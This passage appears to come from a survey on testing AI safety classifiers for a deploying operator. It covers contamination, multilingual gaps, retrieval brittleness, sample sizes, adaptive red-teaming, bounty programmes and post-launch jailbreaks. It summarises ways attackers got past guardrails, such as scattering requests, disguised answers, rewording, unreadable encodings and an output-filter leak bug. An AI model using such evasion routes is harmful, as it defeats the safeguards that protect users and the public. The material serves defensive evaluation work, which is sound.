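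An overall score can hide all of this. Kramár and colleagues combine the conditions into a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The ordinary attention probe missed 87.9% of attacks in long prompts, but its weighted error was 3.5%. Plain MultiMax missed 0.4% of those attacks but had a weighted error of 5.4% because it raised more false alarms. The weighting is reasonable for a service with few attackers, but an operator worried about long prompts would choose the wrong probe by looking only at the average.

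Google's list has no separate conditions for language, tool use, images or the model's responses. It suits a study of one kind of misuse in prompts, so the bank would have to extend it.

### Public prompts and new ones

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that classifier developers can train on them. Benchmark contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in the training data, so a high score partly reflects memorization. This can happen through ordinary practice. For example, Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard partly on jailbreak prompts that users had shared online, from a collection that other researchers use for testing.

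*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) used prompts from that collection in a test of ten open classifiers. Of the 1,445 prompts in the test, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that contamination may make benchmark scores misleading, and that buyers should judge classifiers mainly by how well they generalize.

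Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones (about 7%). A classifier that passes nearly everything therefore scores lower on the new set even if its recall, the share of harmful prompts it catches, is the same in both. Recall on each set can be estimated because Young also reports each classifier's overall accuracy on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts. The estimates below assume that each classifier handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets, and they cover the nine classifiers for which Young gives separate public and new scores.

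| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% | 9% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% | 6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% | 10% |
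| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% | 4% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% | 3% |

The drop for Qwen3Guard is real, since its recall fell by about 60 points, far more than the 8.2-point margin of error that Young gives for the new set. But Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy and only about 3 points of recall, so nearly all of its apparent failure to generalize comes from the mix of prompts.

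The small drop for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is also weak evidence in its favor. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and made errors on a third of the harmless ones. Random guessing would also show no drop, with 50% accuracy on both sets. On these figures, neither this classifier nor Llama Guard 3 1B would be usable for automatic blocking, although Young suggests that one of them may be the better choice where new attacks are likely. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught nearly as many of the new attacks, with about a third as many errors on harmless prompts.

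The new prompts also differ from the public ones in content. Most public prompts are open requests for harm or well-known jailbreaks, while many of the new ones sound like ordinary business, such as a customer asking for a late refund because a grandmother has died, or someone who claims to work for a vendor asking how to get into the vendor database. Young counts nearly all the borderline cases that classifiers let through as missed harm, and Young's examples of borderline cases include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Many operators would want to answer that question, and most safety taxonomies don't cover refund pleas, so some of the "misses" are disagreements about policy.

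Young wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, and acknowledges this bias and that contamination is unproven. Memorization, difficulty and policy could each explain part of the drop, and the study can't separate their effects.

A better-controlled test would vary the prompts' age and framing separately. The researcher would write new prompts as blunt as the public ones and reword some public prompts as business requests. If a classifier caught the old blunt prompts but missed the new blunt ones, contamination would be the likely cause. If it caught blunt prompts of any age but missed the reworded ones, the framing would be the cause. Where developers publish their training data, as the Allen Institute did for WildGuard, anyone can also search it for near-copies of test items. An operator can avoid contamination in its own suite by keeping some items private.

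Two of Young's other findings affect how an operator should run the audit:

- Accuracy can depend on the instructions wrapped around each prompt. ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven templates, while Qwen3Guard-8B varied by only one point. The operator should test with the exact template that it will use in service.
- Some classifiers stop classifying. In 13.6% of its responses, Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the prompt as a chatbot would, in some cases writing the harmful content itself. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did this in 11.1% of responses. The test software needs a rule for outputs that contain no label, and so does the deployed service.

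Young's suite would itself leave many cells of the bank's table empty, since it contains only single English messages.

### Local languages

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) present RabakBench, a benchmark for exactly the languages the bank needs. It has 1,341 items in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, and translations of every item into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The Singlish items come from local web forums and from programs that searched for text that existing classifiers got wrong. Three language models labelled the items by majority vote, and human experts checked samples of the labels and translations.

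The items are the same in each language, so the differences between languages don't come from differences in subject matter. The table gives F1 for some of the 13 systems the team tested.

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
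| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

WildGuard did about as well as Qwen3Guard in Singlish but failed almost completely in Tamil. About 77% of the items are unsafe, so its Tamil F1 of 2.3 means it caught 12 to 16 of roughly 1,027 unsafe texts. The bank couldn't have predicted this from an English score, or even from the Singlish one.

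The high scores are harder to interpret because 77% of the items are unsafe, so a system that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, higher than any score in the table. RabakBench can therefore expose a collapse in recall, but its F1 scores don't show whether a classifier flags harmless messages too often. Such false positives are a serious risk with local speech. Singlish speakers talk of jumping onto the metro tracks to express frustration, and most of the systems flagged the phrase as self-harm.

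Chua and colleagues used four of the tested systems, including Bedrock and Llama Guard 3, to find difficult Singlish items, which probably lowered those systems' scores. They also used a threshold of 0.5 for every system that gave probabilities. Choosing a threshold for each language might recover some of the lost recall.

### Specialist subjects

Choi and colleagues built a test set of 2,275 items covering finance, medicine and law. They collected technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them, and kept an item only if at least two of three language models assigned it to the same harm category. WildGuard had an F1 of 84.4 on the prompts, Llama Guard 3 had 71.1, and ShieldGemma had 17.3. ShieldGemma scored 38.5 on medical prompts but only 2.4 on financial ones, so even a separate score for specialist subjects would be too coarse for the bank.

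ExpGuard, the team's own classifier, scored 93.3. When the team retrained it without the specialist examples, it scored 85.3, about the same as WildGuard. Almost all of its lead on prompts therefore depends on training data that the team made in the same way as the test. The 93.3 is probably too high an estimate for questions that real customers write, although this isn't contamination, since the training and test items differ. On responses, removing the specialist data lowered the score only from 92.7 to 92.0, still well above WildGuard's 77.4.

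The finance labels have the best support, because several of the authors, who have worked in banking, checked them. Their judgements agreed closely with the language models' labels (kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses). No doctor or lawyer checked the labels for the other fields.

### Retrieved documents

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document collection and adds relevant passages to the user's question. If the classifier receives this combined prompt, its verdict may change even though the user's request hasn't. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using 6,795 harmful queries from existing benchmarks with five Wikipedia passages added to each. The study compared the verdicts of three Llama Guard versions and two general OpenAI models with and without the passages.

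On average, the classifiers changed their verdict on 10.9% of prompts, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its verdicts. When the classifiers judged responses to these prompts, they changed 8.4% of their verdicts on average. The team checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were from right to wrong.

A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes in verdict. The passages mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe", so on harmless queries that resemble harmful ones they corrected more false alarms than they caused. A suite with only harmless look-alikes would therefore make retrieval appear to improve the classifier. Telling the classifiers to ignore the passages reduced the number of changes in most cases. But for four of the five classifiers, a larger share of the remaining changes on prompts went from right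 to wrong.

The bank can repeat this test on its own traffic without labels by scoring each prompt with and without its documents and counting the changed verdicts. Reviewers then need to label only the prompts whose verdict changed. The bank's own rate could be higher or lower, because Wikipedia passages attached to benchmark queries are an artificial combination. The bank could also show the classifier only the user's question, but then nothing would screen the documents.

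### Agent traces and other media

An assistant that can transfer money may do harm through an action, even if no single message looks harmful. Pham and colleagues tested classifiers on ATBench, a set of long records of AI agents using tools. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 9.8 on ATBench, compared with 75 to 85 on four prompt benchmarks. Specialization for agents didn't always help. PolicyGuard-4B, which detects policy violations, scored 87.6 on its developers' own benchmark and 7.1 on ATBench.

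The small Qwen3Guard model was also overconfident on the records. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its actual accuracy, was 49 percentage points on ATBench, compared with at most 8 on the prompt benchmarks. A threshold that the bank set on chat messages would not be valid for tool logs.

Pham and colleagues then had a language model rewrite 1,000 existing test cases as conversations, agent records and records of several agents working together. After training on these, the same small model scored 66.4 on ATBench, about the same as GPT-5.2, and did almost as well as before on ordinary prompts. This suggests that much of the original failure came from the unfamiliar format. But the rewritten records also included kinds of failure that only agents have, so the model may have learned new harms as well as new formats. An operator can use the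 same method to fill empty cells in its test suite and compare each rewritten item with the original prompt.

Images, audio and video add still more combinations. Of the eight earlier benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compare, three contain only text, four pair text with one other medium, and one covers text, images, audio and video. Their own suite, Omni-UBench, has 183,977 items from 37 sources and includes queries that combine three media. They found that dedicated classifiers still struggled when the harm came from combining media, for example when a harmless-looking question referred to something in an image. A suite that tests text and images separately would miss such cases.

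### How many items each condition needs

Filling a cell with a few examples can show that a classifier fails badly there, but it can't show that failures are rare. If a classifier misses a share *p* of harmful items, the probability that it misses none of *n* independent items is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result still allows at 95% confidence:

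*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of 300 items finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 items with no misses for that condition alone. The table gives the upper limit when the test finds a few misses.

| Misses found | 30 items | 300 items | 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
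| 1 | 14.9% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.26% |

The same limits apply to false alarms on harmless items. Google's error rates on harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the set probably had 61 conversations. The preferred probe's 11.5% would then be seven false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 22%.

The items also have to be independent. If the operator puts each of 30 harmful requests into 10 jailbreak templates, it has 300 prompts but only 30 requests. With *m* versions of each request and a correlation ρ between the results for versions of the same request, *n* prompts are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For ρ = 0.5, the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 55, and a perfect result is still consistent with a miss rate of about 5%.

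Testing every combination at full size would take too many items. Ten harm categories, four languages, two lengths, and prompts with and without retrieved documents make 160 combinations. At 3,000 harmful items each, the bank would need 480,000. It could instead start with 20 per combination, or 3,200 in all, which is about as many as one full-size test. If the classifier misses all 20 in a combination, its miss rate there is at least 86% at 95% confidence, so a collapse like WildGuard's in Tamil would be obvious.

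The bank can then add items where traffic is heaviest or a miss would do the most damage. Judging by the results above, a miss rate of 0.1% is usually out of reach, and a rougher estimate may be enough for a decision. About 140 harmful items are enough to estimate a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points. Large samples are more useful for harmless content, because operators need error rates of 0.1% or less there and their own traffic can supply thousands of examples.

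## Measuring robustness against deliberate attack

A coverage audit checks conditions that ordinary users create. People who want a forbidden answer look for inputs the operator didn't think of, and they change their approach when one fails. A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks through the system. In an adaptive test, people or programs develop attacks against that system, see what it blocks and try again.

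### Why fixed lists overstate robustness

Developers often train classifiers on the kinds of attacks that public benchmarks contain, so a good benchmark score may not mean the classifiers can resist new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of adaptive attacks on published defences, warns that defences easily overfit to the small attack datasets now available. Defences that merely reported near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

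Automated attacks only partly solve this problem. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences in the same study, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human red-teamers collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The human figure doesn't describe what a typical person could do alone, but it is still relevant because an operator also faces many attackers.

A static test can even rank two classifiers in the wrong order. The probe that Kramár and colleagues preferred missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. But the probe missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories, about twice as many as Flash. This was still a fairly mild test, because a model wrote each story in one pass.

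Replaying old attacks against a new system is also misleading. Sharma and colleagues took a random 10% of the prompts from their human red-teaming and ran them against several configurations of Claude. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% against the normal model, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rate for the model with no safety training is surprisingly low, probably because red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, so even a full answer often contained little harmful content. Without that figure, a reader would credit the classifiers with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

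### Designing an adaptive test

The organiser of an adaptive test has to decide what attackers should try to obtain, what they may use and what counts as success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call these choices the threat model. They argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it accurately. Otherwise, comparing them is like comparing the three-year survival rate under one medical treatment with the two-year rate under another, and a larger sample doesn't fix the problem.

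**Target questions.** The organiser picks forbidden questions that attackers must get the system to answer. Their difficulty varies widely: in Anthropic's 2025 programme, only four reports contained an answer to the most resistant question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a real attacker would need answered. The model should also refuse the questions when asked directly, because an attack achieves nothing if the model would have answered anyway. The benchmark GuidedBench imposes this condition, according to *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), an evaluation of combined defences.

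**Access and incentives.** Results depend on how much attackers know about the defence, how many attempts they get, what feedback they receive and what they earn. Suppose each attempt at a question has an independent 1% chance of success. Counting single attempts gives a success rate of 1%. Allowing 100 attempts and counting the question as broken if any of them works gives 63%, for the same system and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the method of combining attempts as part of what a success rate means.

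**Grading.** A reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless, because some attacks make the model worse at its task. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Anthropic therefore grades each answer against those of a model without safeguards. The procedure has four steps:

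1. A model without safety training answers the target question several times.
2. A language model turns those answers into a rubric, a list of the key information they contain.
3. Another language model checks how many items on the rubric the attacker's answer covers.
4. The organiser divides this score by the average score of the undefended model.

In Anthropic's bounty programmes, an answer counts as a success if it gets at least half the score of an answer from the undefended model. Automated graders make mistakes, so the organiser should compare a sample of their grades with human judgements. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* did this for four graders before choosing which to use, because measured success depends on the grader as well as on the questions.

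An organiser can count each harmful answer as a success or require a universal jailbreak, which is one method that works on nearly all the questions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 of them judged attacks by success rate alone.

### What a failed attack proves

Attackers may fail because the system is robust or because they weren't good enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, gives a way to express this. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that a campaign breaks an unsafe system, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the probability that it breaks an acceptably safe one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

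(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)

In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so its failure divides the odds that a system is unsafe by 9. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of safe systems, its failure divides those odds by only 1.5. Reporting only the 90% would hide this difference. By comparison, if a fixed benchmark of 520 prompts finds no harmful answers, the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by less than a quarter.

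Nobody knows *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub> for a real campaign, but an organiser can learn something about them by having the same people attack an older system with known weaknesses. If they break the old system but not the new one, their failure is stronger evidence that the new system is robust than it would be without that comparison.

### Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues ran the first large public test of this kind on their weapons classifiers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. An estimated 183 took an active part, defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked by the classifiers at least three times. The team used usage logs to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This figure may be too high because the team calibrated it on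 self-reported hours.

Participants had to find one method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the defence to them and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report answered. For most of the programme, participants learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once. A non-expert attacker wouldn't have this feedback, because they couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

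None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as the undefended model's. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level. When the team required as much detail as the undefended model gave, no report covered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all of their reports. One report had seemed to cover all ten, but it relied on the software bug that let text through after the classifier had flagged it.

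Many of the better scores came from weaknesses in the grading. Long, rambling answers earned points through volume, and the team believes many of them were much less useful than their scores suggest. Grading can also err the other way, because the rubric had trouble separating general knowledge from information that would help.

To relate the results to actual harm, Sharma and colleagues imagined a weapons project as a series of steps, each requiring an answer. They gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their best participant, and a partial answer otherwise. For a ten-step project, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step would be 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%, assuming the steps are independent and equally hard. A real attacker could also fill some gaps from other sources, so the calculation is only an illustration, as the team points out.

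The most serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. A classifier that blocks so much ordinary conversation will also block many attacks. Participants could also earn their reward with answers half as detailed as an undefended model's, so they had little reason to look for better ones.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the definition of success, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. Anthropic's definition makes sense if an attacker needs reliable help at almost every step, but less sense if one good answer is enough. In that case, the nine reports with answers to more than six questions are serious failures.

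### The deployable version

In a separate automated test, Sharma and colleagues ran the later classifiers, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, on 5,681 held-out attempts to obtain answers to ten chemical-weapons questions. The attempts relied on techniques that the team had not used to vary the training data. The team had also removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safeguards.

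The model refused more than 95% of the attack prompts with classifiers, compared with 14% without them. No single technique got the guarded model to answer all ten questions. This test defined success more broadly than the bounty programme did, because an answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics in the undefended model's answers, including at least two harmful ones.

The 95% is good evidence that the classifiers generalise beyond their training examples, but it comes from a fixed list of attacks. The list included attacks designed to get around guarded systems, some of them from internal work on prototypes, but nobody revised them after seeing what this version blocked. The 2025 paper therefore tests the deployable system only against fixed attacks, and its adaptive test is of a system too strict to deploy.

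Anthropic also ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025 (The Decoder, 2025). According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, the system withstood attacks for five days from 339 participants, who sent more than 300,000 messages. Four people then got past all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak. If the summary is accurate, the earlier "no universal jailbreak" result did not hold when a different group tried under different rules.

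### The January 2026 comparison

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran bounty tests on four systems, including the one they call production-grade. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an undefended model's answers. The last column of the table adds a 95% confidence interval for each rate.

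| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Last generation" | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

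The rate for the final system is just over a quarter of the "last generation" rate, but it comes from a single discovery. The intervals are based on a Poisson process, in which each query has the same small, independent chance of revealing a vulnerability. If the expected number of discoveries is μ, the probability of finding one or none is *e*<sup>−μ</sup>(1 + μ). The upper limit is μ = 5.57, where this probability falls to 2.5%. The lower limit is μ = 0.025, where the probability of finding at least one, 1 − *e*<sup>−μ</sup>, is 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 198 thousand queries gives 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. For the 13 discoveries in the "last generation", the limits are 6.92 and 22.23, and dividing by 695 thousand queries gives 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand.

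The two intervals overlap for most of their length, but the systems could still differ in vulnerability. If they were equally vulnerable, their 14 discoveries would tend to split in proportion to the number of queries each received, and the final system would have one discovery or none about 15% of the time. The result favours the final system, but chance could easily explain it. The true uncertainty is even larger because discoveries aren't independent. One skilled participant can find several related weaknesses in the same week.

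#### What else differed between the tests

As the table shows, the guarded model changed between tests along with the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change of model affected the comparison between the first two systems much, because the earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

For the two-stage cascade and the final system, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading rubrics, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more for attacks that answered every question and less for partial ones. Better information and higher rewards should have made the later tests tougher, which counts in favour of the newer systems. Lower pay for partial attacks may have had the opposite effect, because an attack that answered six of the eight questions still counts as a high-risk vulnerability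 but earned less.

The participants may also have been more experienced. In May 2025 Anthropic moved participants from an earlier bounty to an invitation-only programme on Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

The number of queries is a poor measure of effort. In the later tests, queries no longer used up participants' credits, so participants had less reason to limit how many they sent. The final system received about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. Someone who sends thousands of small variations of a failed attack lowers the discovery rate without making the system safer. Anthropic did exclude users whose queries the classifiers refused less than 5% of the time, since they were probably using the free access for other purposes.

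Discovery time is an alternative measure, but it is hard to compare between systems with different numbers of discoveries. The participant who found the one vulnerability in the final system reported that it took 30 hours, and according to the paper, the quickest discovery on every other system took less time. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single one, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

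#### Universal attacks and outside experts

Bounty participants found four attacks on the "last generation" system that drew answers to all eight questions with half the detail an undefended model gives, after an average of 27 hours' work. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none on the two-stage cascade or the final system.

The two-stage cascade went through 569,000 bounty queries without a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote in the paper, however, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore applies only to the people who took part and the resources they had. The paper acknowledges attacks on various versions by the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI, but it doesn't report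 how experts of this kind fared against the final system.

### Google's assessment of its own probes

Kramár and colleagues are more pessimistic about Google's probes for detecting cyberattack requests. They write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks" and cite research arguing that such a reduction is extremely difficult, if not impossible. A probe that takes almost no compute to run and catches most unsophisticated misuse is still worth having, even if a determined attacker can get past it.

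Google's 42.5% and Anthropic's 0.005 per thousand measure different things. Google counted single prompts that its probe failed to flag and for which another model judged Gemini's answers harmful. Anthropic counted methods that got detailed answers to most of a set of questions, then divided that count by all the queries participants sent, including thousands of failed experiments. A system could miss many single prompts and still have few vulnerabilities by Anthropic's definition.

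The subject matter probably also contributes to the difference. Requests for help with a cyberattack look much like requests for help with legitimate security work, and somewhat like ordinary programming questions. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot how to scale up production of a nerve agent, so a weapons classifier can block more aggressively without annoying many users.

### Commercial moderation services under rewording

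There is much less public evidence on robustness for the broader categories that most services moderate, such as insults and hate. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four commercial services on English comments from a public toxicity dataset and on 1,147 comments from political forums on Reddit. They changed the comments either by translating a sentence into German and back or by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the comment, without telling it to avoid detection.

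For each service, the table shows the percentage-point change in the share of comments flagged, as a range over five sets of comments.

| Service | After translation and back | After rewriting by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 4.7–5.7 | 20–32 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 2.8–6.4 | 9–17 |
| Perspective API | 1.3–2.6 | 7–14 |
| Clarifai | 1.7–2.9 | 5–13 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the services. A service that flags only 10% of comments to begin with can't lose more than 10 points, however fragile it is. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out. Achara and Chhabra used a threshold of 0.5 for every service that returned scores, although Perspective's documentation recommends 0.7 or higher.

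Following the comments that a service originally flagged is more informative. Of the Reddit comments that OpenAI's service originally flagged, it still flagged only 35% after GPT-3.5 rewrote them. Some of the others were no longer harmful, because rewriting can replace an insult with a milder word. Achara and Chhabra checked 100 harmful Reddit comments by hand and found that 16 had become harmless after rewriting. If the same share of the originally flagged comments became harmless, about half of them were still harmful but the service missed them.

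This experiment tested text-moderation-007, which OpenAI may since have improved on. But nobody was trying to evade moderation. Someone who wanted to get an abusive message through could reword it repeatedly and keep whichever version worked, so the results probably understate what a deliberate attacker could achieve.

### Weapons classifiers and broad moderation

An attacker seeking help with weapons development needs many correct answers, and the provider can accept some wrong refusals on a small range of subjects. Anthropic's tests support the claim that, under these conditions, classifiers can make a universal jailbreak difficult, typically requiring tens of hours of skilled work, while refusing about 0.05% of traffic. The tests don't show that such an attack is impossible, and there is at most suggestive evidence that the newest system is harder to break than its predecessors.

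An operator moderating abuse and harassment would learn almost nothing from a low rate of universal jailbreaks. An abuser doesn't need a method that works across many requests, because a single message that gets through can cause harm. The sender also already knows what the message should say, so there is no undefended model to grade it against. And the line between a forbidden insult and a permitted rude remark is much less clear than the line between high-school chemistry and a weapon.

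An operator could adapt the bounty design by giving red-teamers a set of forbidden messages, letting them revise each one after a block, and having human reviewers confirm that the version that got through still breaks the policy. The operator could then measure the share of messages that get through within one, five and ten attempts at the threshold the service uses. The later figures could be much worse than the first. A classifier with 90% recall stops nine out of ten harmful messages on the first attempt, but if every revision had an independent 10% chance of passing, it would stop only about 35% of people who tried ten times.

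## Testing again after launch

The tests described so far measure a system on one date. After launch, attackers learn and the operator changes parts of the system, so a good result can stop being true without anyone noticing.

### Why results go out of date

Attackers share methods that work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes an expert who broke one system's biology safeguards in 10 minutes by finding and applying a weakness that was already public. Once a working method is on a forum, an attack takes little more time than looking it up, so the system becomes easier to break even if its operator changes nothing.

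An old classifier can also become less effective when the chat model is replaced. The Institute notes that a more capable model may be easier to attack, because an attacker can converse with it in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. The classifier's score on its old test set would not change, because that set contains no such conversations. The operator also can't count on a more capable model to resist attacks better, since the Institute found almost no relation between general capability and robustness in data from a public attack competition (an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation).

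Traffic and policy change as well. A service that opens in a new country may receive messages in languages its test suite doesn't cover, and a policy change makes some old labels wrong. A failure can also become more or less serious under a fixed policy. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. An operator that keeps old failures as test items therefore has to review their labels from time to time.

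### Failures outside the classifier

In the bounty programme that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, the one apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the text. They concluded that red-teamers should attack the deployment software as well as the classifiers.

The 128-token delay mattered because it was about a fifth of a typical answer, based on the average of 607 tokens in the team's sample of Claude.ai traffic. An offline test couldn't have found the error, because it compares the classifier's scores with the labels, and the scores were correct. Finding it takes an end-to-end test, in which the tester sends requests through the public interface, saves the text that arrives and compares it with the classifier's log. The number of tokens that arrive after a flag should be zero, or a small number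 that the operator has chosen.

End-to-end tests can also find faults around the classifier that wouldn't affect its F1 score. For example, if the classifier times out under heavy load, the service might deliver the answer unchecked. A new mobile app might also send its requests by a route that skips the output check.

A weakness can also lie between two parts that each work well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues kept attacking Anthropic's separate prompt and response classifiers and found two kinds of attack that got past them. One scattered a harmful request through a longer text so that no single piece looked harmful. The other made the model disguise its answer. Most of these attacks also made the model's answers worse, but the team still designed the exchange classifier in response, because attackers could probably develop versions that reduced answer quality less.

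### The Claude Fable 5 report

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a failure discovered within days of launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, on 9 June 2026, with classifiers to block requests for help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to the model on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

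Anthropic reports that the service now blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the 99% is based on or how much false alarms increased. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, and an attacker who studied the new classifier might find a variation that works better.

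It is debatable how serious the original failure was. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. The company argues that the technique only got requests through from a "safety margin" of probably harmless ones, which the classifiers block deliberately so that fewer dangerous requests get through. If so, attackers gained nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government at first considered the report serious enough to restrict the model.

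Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are now drafting a common way to grade such reports. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone can find it

The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), which assessors can raise but not lower. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. A smaller operator can't staff such a team, but it can decide in advance who may tighten a threshold or switch off a feature at night.

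### A retesting procedure

An operator can decide before launch which events will trigger new tests.

| Event | What may have broken | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New chat model | Classifiers that can't follow its output; probes that read its activations | The whole stack, including adaptive attacks |
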